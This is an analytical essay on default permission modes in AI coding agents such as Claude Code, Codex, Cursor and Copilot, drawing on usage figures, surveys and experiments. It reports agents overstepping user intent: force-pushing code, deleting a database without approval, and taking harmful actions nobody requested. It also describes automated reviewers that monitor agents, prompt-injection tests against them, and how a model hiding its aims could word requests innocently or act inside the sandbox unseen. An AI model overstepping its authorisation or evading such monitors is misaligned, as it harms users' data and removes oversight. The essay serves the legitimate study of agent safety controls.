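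Users can also set limits in ordinary language. If someone types "don't push", meaning don't send code to the server, the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes until the user lifts the instruction. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. A deny rule is safer because Claude Code stores it separately and applies it in every mode.

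### From option to default

Anthropic introduced automated review as a research preview in late March 2026 (*Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026*, 2026). At first, only Team plans could use it, and only after an administrator approved it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Everyone else approved each file change and shell command, or found a way around the prompts.

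Anthropic's engineering article recommended the early version to people who would otherwise run the agent with full access, and for tasks where approving each step added too little safety to be worth the trouble. It warned that people who carefully checked every action would, by switching to it, be replacing their own judgment with a classifier that sometimes makes mistakes.

The switch on 14 August applied to the individual subscriptions, Pro and Max, and to Team. It included users who had never chosen a mode but were careful about what they approved. Anthropic justified the change with tests in which the classifier did at least as well as users' own approvals. Those tests help assess whether the new default is safer on average, but the default now also applies to people for whom Anthropic's engineers had not recommended it.

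Anthropic gave large companies and users of its programming interface longer to prepare, leaving automated review optional for them in August so that administrators could review the change. On 25 September it became the default for interactive sessions that ran through other companies' cloud services or had usage reporting switched off. On 28 September, with version 2.1.283, Anthropic extended the default to interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code, on every plan and provider (Anthropic, 2026). Users who had already set a starting mode kept it.

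On 29 September, some scripted sessions with no configured mode began starting in automated review too. On 16 October, Anthropic moved scripts back to manual approval if they ran on third-party cloud services, had usage reporting turned off or ran on fresh installations. For a user affected by both changes, a script left untouched since the summer would have had its starting mode changed twice in about three weeks.

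Anthropic then extended the default beyond programming. On 22 October, it updated its August announcement to say that automated review would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations.

### What else Anthropic decides

In the August change, Anthropic decided both the starting mode and which users to ask about switching. At first it made the one-time offer only to some of the users who had saved another mode, and from 29 September it extended the offer to those on third-party cloud services and those with usage reporting off.

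The mode a session starts in also depends on the order in which Claude Code reads settings files. A project's settings file comes with the code. It can start a terminal session in manual approval but cannot switch on automated review or full access, presumably so that downloaded code can't loosen the checks on itself. According to Anthropic's September documentation, if a project file requested automated review, Claude Code ignored the request and used the built-in default instead of the mode in the user's own settings file. On Pro, Max and Team plans, that default was automated review, so a user who had saved manual approval could end up in automated review anyway.

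Anthropic can also turn off automated review from its own servers, and new sessions then start in manual approval. Anthropic therefore decides whether the mode is available to users, as well as whether it is the default.

**Hard limits.** Claude Code does not automatically approve certain actions, whatever the mode. These include recognised commands to delete the whole disk or the user's home folder, and any use of a tool covered by an explicit ask rule. In manual approval, the user gets a prompt before such a deletion. In automated review, the classifier decides, so the command may run without a person checking it. Users normally get a prompt for these deletions even in full access, although by December they could turn it off, according to Anthropic.

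Anthropic designed the automated review classifier never to approve sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. To do that, the user has to leave automated review or run the command personally. An organisation can add other actions to this list, and they stay blocked even if an employee asks for them.

**Saved allow rules.** Programmers who tire of permission prompts often write a rule that allows any command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything, the rule allows almost everything. When a session enters automated review, Claude Code suspends such broad rules and sends the commands to the classifier. It keeps narrow rules, such as one that only allows a project's tests to run. The settings file doesn't change, and the broad rules apply again when the user leaves the mode.

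The August default therefore added a check for programmers with a broad Python rule, whose commands had been running unseen, but removed the check that other users had been making themselves by reading every prompt. Both kinds of user may have kept the preset, so a count of those who did would not distinguish between them.

**Administrators.** If a company sets manual approval as the default, employees can still switch to automated review unless an administrator disables it. A separate setting blocks full access. Since version 2.1.251, disabling automated review centrally also applies to sessions that are already running.

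Administrators can also give the classifier a list of systems that belong to the company. By default, Anthropic sets the classifier to trust only the working directory and the servers already linked to that project, so it blocks actions such as writing to a team's cloud storage. A company that never fills in the list keeps this stricter setting, which users will probably find more irritating.

**Cost.** Each classifier check uses tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. A week before the August change, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on the affected plans for these tokens. Otherwise, users might have noticed the new default in their usage and had a reason to switch away from it. Anthropic said in August that it planned to waive the charge for enterprise and API customers too, but they were still paying it in late September, according to the company's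 documentation.

**The contents of a mode.** Anthropic can change what automated review permits without changing the mode's name or the user's setting. In the early version, the classifier blocked the agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch. By September, it allowed pushes to most branches, including the main one, as long as the code broke no other rule. Over the same months, Anthropic added more actions to the blocked list, including printing a live password in the conversation, disabling a test that guards a security feature, and deleting files in a shared temporary folder by pattern instead of by name.

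Someone who chose automated review in March and kept that setting would have had noticeably different permissions by the autumn. Most of the additions made the mode stricter, though the change to pushes made it looser. Updates like these can change one term in the formula for risk exposure, the share of dangerous actions that get through, even if no user changes mode and the default stays the same.

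### Codex, Cursor and Copilot

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, relies more on a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections an agent can reach. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but it works separately from the permission modes and the user has to turn it on. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the Codex default as of 30 April 2026. The agent could read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands inside the sandbox without asking, but it had no network access. It had to ask the user before going beyond these limits, even to fetch an ordinary web page.

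Before April, the main alternative was Full Access, which removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. OpenAI then added a third choice, Auto-review, which keeps the sandbox but has a second agent, instead of a person, review the main agent's requests to go beyond it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The main agent can still edit the same folders and still has no network access of its own.

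Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox, where nobody reviewed them. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Instead, the second agent reviewed them, approving 713 and refusing seven. After four of the refusals the main agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user, who was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720.

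In this design, about 93% of actions never reached a human or model reviewer, so the location of the sandbox boundary mattered more to most of the agent's work than the choice of reviewer.

OpenAI's reviewer can use more information than Anthropic's. It receives the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can look things up before deciding. After a refusal, Codex tells the main agent not to pursue the same result another way. The agent's current turn ends after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

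The two products also differ in what a user can do about a refusal. In Claude Code, the user can retry the action with manual approval. In Codex, the user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks that retry too. The reviewer takes the user's approval into account, but can still refuse if its policy does not let users override that kind of block. A Codex user who wants the final say has to change the reviewer or the policy.

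Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, made its own Auto-review the default for new users in June 2026. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that existing users had to turn it on in the settings. Its reviewer is a small model that can open files in the project, which helps with a command such as `python script.py`, whose effect depends on what the file contains. Saved rules and the sandbox settle most actions without reaching the reviewer. The reviewer blocked about 4% of the actions that did reach it, and about 7% of conversations included at least one interruption.

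Cursor's approach to existing users resembles that of the US company that enrolled only its new employees in the pension plan in 1998. Two people with the same version of Cursor may have different starting modes because one signed up a month earlier. Unlike Claude Code in August, Cursor did not change anyone's setting without a decision on their part. But if automated review is safer, existing users who never look at their settings do not get the benefit.

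GitHub, which hosts code and makes the Copilot agent, has left the choice to users for longer. According to GitHub (2026), it made a mode called "assisted permissions" generally available on 26 October 2026 in the Copilot app, the command-line version and VS Code, and users have to select it from a menu. In this mode, a language model assesses each request to run a command, open a file location or visit a web address. Copilot goes ahead with requests the model classifies as clearly safe and asks the user about the rest.

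That last step separates Copilot from the other three. When Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Cursor's reviewer blocks an action, the refusal first goes to the agent, which tries another approach. GitHub's reviewer can clear an action without prompting the user, but it refers any action it doesn't clear to a person. Assisted permissions are therefore closer to manual approval with fewer prompts.

Despite its name, Copilot's manual mode does not always ask before running a command. When the agent asks to use a command, the user can approve it once or for the rest of the session. In an example from GitHub's documentation, Copilot asks to delete one named file. If the user approves the command for the session, Copilot can then run any deletion command without asking again, including one that clears the whole folder. A user could easily think the approval covers only the named file.

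Company administrators have similar powers over Copilot and Claude Code. In Copilot, they can choose the starting mode, disable assisted permissions, or block the mode that allows everything while keeping the assisted one. If their chosen starting mode is unavailable or against policy, the session begins in manual approval.

### Browsers, apps and agents built by others

Outside programming, an agent's mistakes are often harder to reverse. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, but a user can't take back an email that the recipient has read. In some of these cases, developers have left more approvals to the user. OpenAI's Auto-review approves or denies Codex's requests to visit new websites, but requests to operate other applications on the user's computer still go to the user.

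Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, clicks and types on web pages. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic changed its VS Code extension so that the browser agent asks before acting in every session, as it already did in the terminal. Users can allow a site for the rest of the session to avoid repeated questions. Five days later, Anthropic changed its agent for Slack, the workplace chat service, to show users a private card with "Allow once" and "Deny" buttons when an action in a connected service needs their approval. The agent had previously refused such actions.

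These changes added questions in the same month that Anthropic announced automated review as the default for most of its apps. A single developer may therefore preset different amounts of autonomy for a terminal, a browser and a chat service, so users cannot assume that the agent will behave the same way in each.

Presets also pass from one developer to another. Companies can build their own agents on Anthropic's platform, and Claude Code includes a guided setup for doing so. Since 4 November, that setup has by default given a new agent's built-in tools a policy called "Judge risky actions", and a builder who wants the tools to run unchecked has to say so. If a company keeps the default and its product offers no setting of its own, the product's users get Anthropic's preset and cannot change it.

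## Whether agent users keep the preset

Until August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the command line started in manual approval. By June 2026, at least 62% of command-line users had done something to make the agent ask less often. Premise 1, that most users keep the preset, therefore looks false for this cautious default. It may still be true of automated review, which replaced manual approval as the default, because users have less reason to change a setting that rarely interrupts them.

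### What Claude Code users had changed by June 2026

Anthropic published figures on its users' settings when it announced the August switch. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for Bash, the program that runs shell commands. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used full access or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in full access.

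Some people with allow rules had also used full access or "don't ask again", so adding the percentages would count them twice. At least 62% had loosened manual approval in some way, so at most 38% had kept it unchanged. The share who kept it may be lower, because some of the 38% may have written an allow rule or switched to automated review, which was already available.

"Loosened" is a broad category, though. Someone who tried full access once in April counts towards the 62%, and so does someone who clicked "don't ask again" for a command that runs a project's tests. The second person still gets prompts for everything else, so has arguably kept the preset with one exception.

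Many of the allow rules were much broader than that. According to Anthropic, 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Nearly half of all users had in effect switched off manual approval for shell commands on the first reading, and about a quarter on the second. Anthropic also says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, so it was probably higher by the time the default changed.

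The 25% figure counts sessions, so a person who opens ten sessions a day has ten times the weight of someone who opens one. Heavy users turn off approvals more often, so the share of users who routinely started in full access was probably below 25%. Most users may well have kept manual approval as their starting mode but made exceptions to it. Premise 1 would then be true of the starting mode but not of the permissions actually in force, which are what affect risk.

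Anthropic also had some influence over how people left the default. The permission prompt itself included a "don't ask again" option, so a user could loosen the setting with the same click that answered the prompt. Some of the 62% had looked for a different setting, but others had just picked an option in the prompt.

### How settings change with experience

Experienced users are more likely to let the agent act without manual approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined interactive Claude Code sessions among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved all the agent's actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

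Users who reach 750 sessions may have been keener on autonomy from the start, which could explain part of this rise. The study appeared five months after the first of these users signed up, so anyone who got that far had averaged about five or more sessions a day.

Anthropic also points out that its default may have influenced the trend. New users had to approve each action unless they changed the setting, so the rise may partly reflect people gradually adjusting the product to preferences they already had. If so, the default mostly delayed their choice rather than determining it, much as employees who weren't automatically enrolled in pension plans joined later.

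Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, while the most experienced interrupted about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does from a user's message until it stops. Anthropic thinks these users had moved from approving actions in advance to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It concludes that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the developer alone decides it.

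A count of users could mislead about risk if experienced users both run more sessions and fully auto-approve a larger share of them. Suppose a product has 100 users in one month, of whom 80 are new and open 10 sessions each, and 20 are experienced and open 150 each. At Anthropic's rates for the two groups, new users would run about 160 sessions with full auto-approval and experienced users about 1,200. The experienced fifth of users would account for 88% of the fully auto-approved sessions. The numbers of users and sessions are invented, but the result would be similar for any product whose heaviest users are also the most likely to change the preset.

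### Inside OpenAI

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report that a "sizable minority" of the company's internal Codex users had a rule allowing every command that begins with "python", though they give no percentage. They also found a settings file that always let Codex launch another copy of itself with the checks turned off.

These users work at a company that builds agents and tests them for dangerous behaviour, so ignorance probably doesn't explain much of this. Trębacz and colleagues blame frustration with the prompts. They say some users responded by switching to Full Access, while others kept the default but approved commands they did not fully understand. Counting how many users changed the setting would miss the second group.

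By the end of April 2026, a week after OpenAI released Auto-review to the public, the mode accounted for most of the tokens that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app. This suggests that much of the agent's work had quickly moved out of the default mode. Most staff may not have chosen Auto-review, though, because an agent that seldom stops for approval gets through more work and so uses more tokens.

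### What developers report

Anthropic and OpenAI can see their users' settings but not the reasons for them. Surveys can collect those reasons, though they rely on users to report their own settings. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use programming agents. Each rated how much autonomy they gave an agent in up to 11 activities, such as testing and planning, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work).

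The researchers then used a statistical model to divide the variation in these ratings into parts:

rating = overall average + developer + activity + remainder

The "developer" term measures how far one person's ratings tend to lie above or below the average, and the "activity" term measures the same for each kind of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance (95% interval 22.7% to 32.7%), while differences between activities explained only 2.1% (0.4% to 4.8%). The other 70.3% includes measurement error and each person's own pattern, such as trusting an agent with documentation but not with testing.

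These differences between developers are only weak evidence against premise 1. Developers would be expected to differ less than this if they all used one product and kept its preset. But the respondents used many products, and 91% used at least two, so some of the differences could come from different presets. The scale also measured how closely people felt they supervised the agent, not which mode they had selected.

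The small figure for activities may be partly due to product design. Wu and colleagues note that many agents apply permissions to a whole session or project. A developer who has turned off approvals for testing may not turn them back on for security work. In the survey, 53% gave agents high autonomy in testing and 39% did so in security and compliance, a smaller gap than the difference in stakes might suggest.

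Among respondents, 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 53% said they restricted what the agent could access. It is hard to know how many had configured anything, since someone who kept manual approval could truthfully say they required it.

Developers were much more active in choosing a model. Only 27% usually kept the default, while 73% matched the model to the difficulty of the task. These figures don't measure autonomy choices directly, but they show that developers are willing to override a preset when they can see the benefit. A better model gives better answers, and a cheaper one makes a usage limit last longer. Only 9% said that cost and usage limits didn't affect how they used agents.

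All these percentages are uncertain. Wu and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn, referrals and the survey platform Prolific, and people interested enough to volunteer may change their settings more than others do. The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones. They collected the answers in August and September 2026. Claude Code, which 79% of respondents used, changed its default during those months, so "the default" may have meant different modes to different people.

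For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions.

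However, 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time. Salerno and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which participants could set standing rules and set most of them to "ask". A substantial group of users seem to want manual approval, or at least to think they do, and would presumably look for it under any default.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may come from tiredness or a deadline. Similarly, a programmer who turned off the prompts may have wanted fewer interruptions but not fewer checks, and for a long time that combination was hard to get in Claude Code. As Anthropic explained in March 2026, users could set up a sandbox, which was safe but had to be reconfigured for each new capability, or they could take the easier and more dangerous route of starting the program with a single option that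 disabled every prompt.

### Why a cautious default leaks

A small calculation shows how strong the incentive to leave manual approval can be. Suppose that a programmer gets 60 permission prompts a day, spends five seconds on each and works 240 days a year:

time spent = 60 × 5 × 240 = 72,000 seconds = 20 hours a year

Changing the setting takes about a minute. The programmer recovers that time after 12 prompts, before lunch on the first day. By contrast, in the pension model described earlier, adjusting a plan costs an employee the equivalent of $250.

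The figures of 60 prompts a day and five seconds per prompt are assumptions, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. Anthropic's August announcement describes "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. At five seconds each, 24 prompts a day take 8 hours a year, and 300 take 100 hours. Careful reading takes longer. A programmer who spends 30 seconds on each of 60 daily prompts loses 120 hours a year, so the people who get the most protection from manual approval also have the strongest reason to abandon it.

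The calculation leaves out the time the agent spends waiting. If a prompt appears just after the user leaves for an hour-long meeting, work may stop for an hour over an approval that takes five seconds. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) describes human review becoming the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once. As agents take on longer tasks, manual approval causes more delay even if the number of prompts stays the same.

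The model so far explains why people leave a cautious default. To explain why they would stay in a permissive one, it has to include risk. If the programmer's time is worth $60 an hour, the time spent on prompts costs $1,200 a year. Someone who starts in manual approval should leave it unless doing so would raise their risk exposure by more than about $1,200. Someone who starts in a permissive mode should switch to manual approval only if this would reduce their exposure by more than that amount.

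In this version of the model, the developer's choice of default would hardly matter, because the threshold for switching is almost the same in both directions. Fully informed users would end up in the same mode under either default, except the few for whom the minute spent switching, worth $1, outweighs the benefit.

Users notice the prompts every day, but they notice the extra risk of a permissive mode only if something goes wrong. If such a mode gives each user a 2% chance per year of a $100,000 loss, the expected annual loss is $2,000, which is more than the time spent on prompts is worth. Yet 98 users in 100 will see no harm that year, and if they judge by experience, they will conclude that the prompts were a waste of time.

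The model therefore predicts that users will switch from cautious defaults to more autonomous settings, but keep permissive defaults. Manual approval reminds users dozens of times a day that another setting exists. A permissive mode rarely does, so inertia can keep users there, as it does with other defaults.

This prediction fits what Claude Code and Codex users did, but the model was based on that behavior, so the fit isn't much of a test. The 22.4% who want the agent to ask each time are also a problem for the prediction. They may value control for its own sake, or imagine the risk vividly enough without having suffered it. Either would give them a reason to leave a permissive default immediately.

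Automated review also has visible drawbacks. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that about 10% of its Claude Code sessions since mid-May had included a refusal by the classifier. Users annoyed by refusals may switch to full access. Because refusals are much rarer than permission prompts were, the model predicts that users will leave the preset more slowly, though most who leave will still choose less checking.

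### After automated review became the default

The obvious test is how many people have switched away from automated review since August 2026. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published that figure, and neither OpenAI nor Cursor has released a comparable one for its own version.

The closest evidence is a remark about Anthropic's own staff. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI tools, interviewed two members of the Claude Code team at a conference in the summer. They told him that within the company "almost every single person uses auto mode". Automated review is also Anthropic's internal default, so the model would predict this. But these staff build the product, can ask its designers about a refusal, and have colleagues who almost all use the same mode. They may have kept the default because they like it, and nobody reported how many would have chosen it if no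 mode had been preset.

Company-wide adoption is even less informative about individual choice. Garner Health, for instance, used administrator settings to make automated review the default for all 550 employees. If nearly all of them still use it, the employer's preset may have a strong influence, or employees may just have thought it unwise to change the setting at work.

If Anthropic publishes the share of users who keep the default, readers will also need to know which setting the others chose. Users might return to manual approval because they want more checks, or move to full access because they want fewer. Programmers who had allowed every Python command are particularly likely to move to full access, because automated review restores checks they had removed.

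The figure would also be clearest if it followed only the users who had set no default and whom Anthropic moved to automated review on 14 August. People who had saved another mode before August kept it, so a count of everyone in manual approval this autumn would mix people who left automated review with people who never started in it. The June figures reveal least about the users who were moved, since some of them had presumably written allow rules without ever changing their starting mode.

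### People who are not programmers

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who write software for a living. The June figure for allow rules covers only people who use Claude Code from the command line, and both surveys recruited software practitioners. Anthropic says that Claude Code is used overwhelmingly for software engineering and that the results of its February study may not apply to other work.

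People outside software also use agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions. Software jobs were the largest group, followed by business and finance. Outside software, use grew fastest in management, sales and law. The study doesn't break down permission settings by occupation.

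The cost model gives no clear prediction for nontechnical users. A lawyer who can't read a shell command gets little protection from a prompt that displays one. The prompt mostly just interrupts her, so she has a strong reason to turn it off. But she may keep the preset because she doesn't know what an allow rule is, or because she assumes the company chose the safe setting for people like her.

She may also get fewer prompts. In the same study, a typical instruction from someone the researchers' classifier rated a novice at the task set off about five actions, compared with about 12 for an expert. If fewer actions mean fewer interruptions, novices have less reason to leave a cautious default. (Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so a lawyer could be an expert when the agent is sorting contracts.)

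Another difference is that programmers can usually test the agent's work. Anthropic suggests that in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, users may be slower to move from approving each step to general monitoring. If so, accountants and doctors would keep approving each step for longer than programmers did.

The gap in the data became more important in late October 2026, when Anthropic prepared to make automated review the default in most of its apps. Many users of those apps have never opened a terminal. Premise 1 could easily be true of them even though it was false of programmers in June, but so far the only support for this is guesswork and evidence about pensions and cookie banners.

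### A randomised default

A developer could fairly easily test whether the default affects which settings users keep. It would randomly assign new users to start in manual approval or automated review, and show both groups the same menus and reminders. Because the assignment is random, the groups would otherwise be alike, and any later difference between their settings would come from the default.

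Suppose that after three months 90% of those who started in automated review were still there, while 45% of those who started in manual approval had moved to automated review and 55% had stayed. The default effect on use of automated review would be 45 percentage points (90 minus 45). Premise 1 would hold for both groups, but only narrowly for those who started in manual approval. The asymmetry that the cost model predicts would be the difference between the 90% and the 55% who kept their presets.

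About 1,600 users in each group would normally be enough to detect a difference of five percentage points. To learn what users pick without a preset, researchers could ask a third group to choose a setting themselves, like the neutral group in Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation experiment.

The developer would need to record both the mode and the permissions in force. Otherwise, a user who stayed in manual approval but allowed every Python command would count as having kept the default. The results should count actions as well as users, in case a few heavy users run most of the risk.

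Developers often release a change in stages, which weakens the objection that a developer who believes one mode is safer shouldn't assign people to the other. Anthropic moved subscribers to automated review in August and many business users in September. If it had moved a random half of its subscribers a few weeks before the rest, it could have measured how many kept the default with almost no extra work, and nobody would have waited longer than the business users did.

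Outside researchers could help design and check such a study. Anthropic has already run a pilot in which three external institutions used a privacy-protecting tool to do their own research on how people use Claude. That tool analyses conversations, so Anthropic would have to add data on settings.

### Cursor as a natural experiment

Cursor made Auto-review the default for new users only, and so may have come close to running the experiment by accident. A researcher with Cursor's data could compare people who signed up just before the change with people who signed up just after it. The two groups are probably similar, so a sudden jump in the use of Auto-review between them would suggest a default effect.

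The biggest difficulty is that Cursor steered its existing users toward Auto-review. It added a pre-ticked "Enable Auto-review" box to the card on which users approve a command. Anyone who clicked Run without unticking it changed their mode for all future commands. In the company forum thread *Run mode not respected*, a user, Paul_Boudreaux, complained that this violated consent. A staff member replied that the box was "an intentional nudge" and accepted that its effect wasn't clear enough.

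In another forum thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user said they had chosen Allowlist, a mode that runs only pre-approved actions without asking, but Cursor kept returning to Auto-review. The user said they had changed the setting back at least ten times and that the agent had deleted a database without approval. Staff explained that the ticked box caused the return to Auto-review and told the user how to remove it. They defended the design by saying that most people on Allowlist click Run without thinking, so Auto-review is safer for them.

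The approval card therefore gave existing users a second default, which pushed them towards the same mode as the new users. Comparing the two groups would understate the effect of the starting preset, perhaps badly. It would also count people as having chosen Auto-review when they had only meant to approve a command.

The available modes changed at about the same time as the default. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company stopped offering Ask Every Time to new users on 22 May 2026 and introduced Auto-review as the recommended default on 29 May. People who joined in June therefore couldn't choose a mode that had been open to new users in early May. A researcher could avoid this problem by studying only people who joined from 22 May onwards, but that leaves a single week of sign-ups before the new default.

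Some differences would exaggerate the default's effect. News of Auto-review may have attracted people who wanted it. Users who supply their own access key for a model often can't turn the mode on, as staff explained in *The new feature auto-review mode is in grey*. Long-standing customers may be more likely to have such a key. Administrators can also decide which modes their employees see. Excluding company accounts and people with their own keys would remove some of these differences.

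The ticked box might be more useful to a researcher than the sign-up date. Cursor could identify users who deliberately chose Allowlist and then lost it by clicking Run, and count how many switched back. If most never did, a permissive setting would have persisted even among users who had already rejected one, though some might not have noticed the change.

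## How much the default changes the risk users run

Premise 2, that the default largely determines how much risk users run, depends on the permission modes differing in how much danger they stop. In Anthropic's tests, manual approval stopped far less than automated review, even though it prompts users far more often.

### What approval rates show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, its figure was 97%.

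Most prompts concern harmless commands, so these approval rates don't prove that users were careless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves 99.1% of real requests to go beyond the sandbox, so it refuses less often than Claude Code's users do. To judge the reviewer or the users by these rates, we would need to know how many of the requests were dangerous.

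Users are much more critical of plans than of permission prompts. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a fear of harm, but they suggest that people read a proposal when it describes a whole task. Permission prompts come dozens of times a day, and many show only a shell command.

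Independent research also suggests that people check an agent's code more carefully than its actions. In a survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so warning people about the danger may not be enough.

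Even a careful reader may not learn much from a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with a few reports in both groups. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

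### An experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

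The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while automated review blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated review blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated review allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

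The testers would have added little even as a second check, since they refused six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that automated review allowed.

The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The share that automated review blocked stayed about the same. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts.

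Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell from the average whether everyone catches about one in seven or whether one person in seven reads every prompt and the others read none. In the second case, the careful minority could be worse off under automated review. Judging by the table, they would be only slightly worse off, since automated review allowed only six of the 143 commands that people refused. However, people may have caught mainly the obvious commands, and careful readers could have a greater advantage with subtle ones.

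The setup probably made people look less careful than they are at work. The testers had no code of their own at stake and may have wanted to finish quickly. A programmer whose own database is at risk might read more closely. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made the testers more careful.

The setup may also have made the automated reviewer look better than it is, because a planted command may be unrelated to the user's task and therefore easier to catch. In real work, an agent that does something dangerous is often trying to finish the job, so the action can look like reasonable problem-solving. In March, Anthropic had tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude went further than the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

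In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't authorised it to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

Even so, these weaknesses would have to be severe to reverse the result. If automated review catches 83% of dangerous actions in real use, as it did in the March test, users would need to catch them about six times as often as the testers did to match it.

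### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

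Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under automated review. Anthropic found that the share was lower under automated review at every severity level it tested.

This comparison tests premise 2 more directly than the experiment does, because it counts harm and not just approvals. But flagged sessions are not a random sample. If each mode had 100,000 sessions and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of them, 63 of the flagged sessions would be seriously harmful under manual approval and 24 under automated review. If the systems had instead flagged 2,625 of the automated sessions, both modes would have had 63. The flagging rates therefore matter as much as the percentages, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't include them.

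The users also differed, because automated review was still optional in May and June. The people using it had chosen it and may have been doing different work. Some sessions under manual approval probably included commands that an allow rule had let through without a prompt. When those commands caused harm, the session was nominally under manual approval, but the user had not misjudged a prompt.

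The harm rate was 2.6 times as high under manual approval as under automated review, a smaller gap than the 7.8-fold difference in commands that got through in the experiment (910 against 116). The gap may be smaller because agents under automated review attempt more dangerous actions, because real dangers are harder for the classifier to recognise than planted ones, or because real users are more careful than paid testers. The flagged sessions aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

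### Other tests of automated review

OpenAI tested its reviewer mainly on synthetic cases, because its staff's sessions contained too few dangerous actions. In one test, an overeager agent tried to weaken security, do something irreversible or transfer data the user hadn't meant to share. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 90.3% of these actions.

They also tested prompt injection, an attack in which a web page or file contains hostile instructions for the agent. The reviewer refused 99.3% of attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, mostly because the reviewer rated the additional cases as too minor to block, and the researchers often agreed. On the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench, the reviewer would have refused at least one action in 96.1% of sessions.

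Trębacz and colleagues didn't have people review the same cases, so these results can't show how much safer Auto-review is than manual approval. They found ways to mislead the reviewer during attack tests and warn that it gives no guarantee. A model deliberately hiding its aims could word a request to seem innocent, or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

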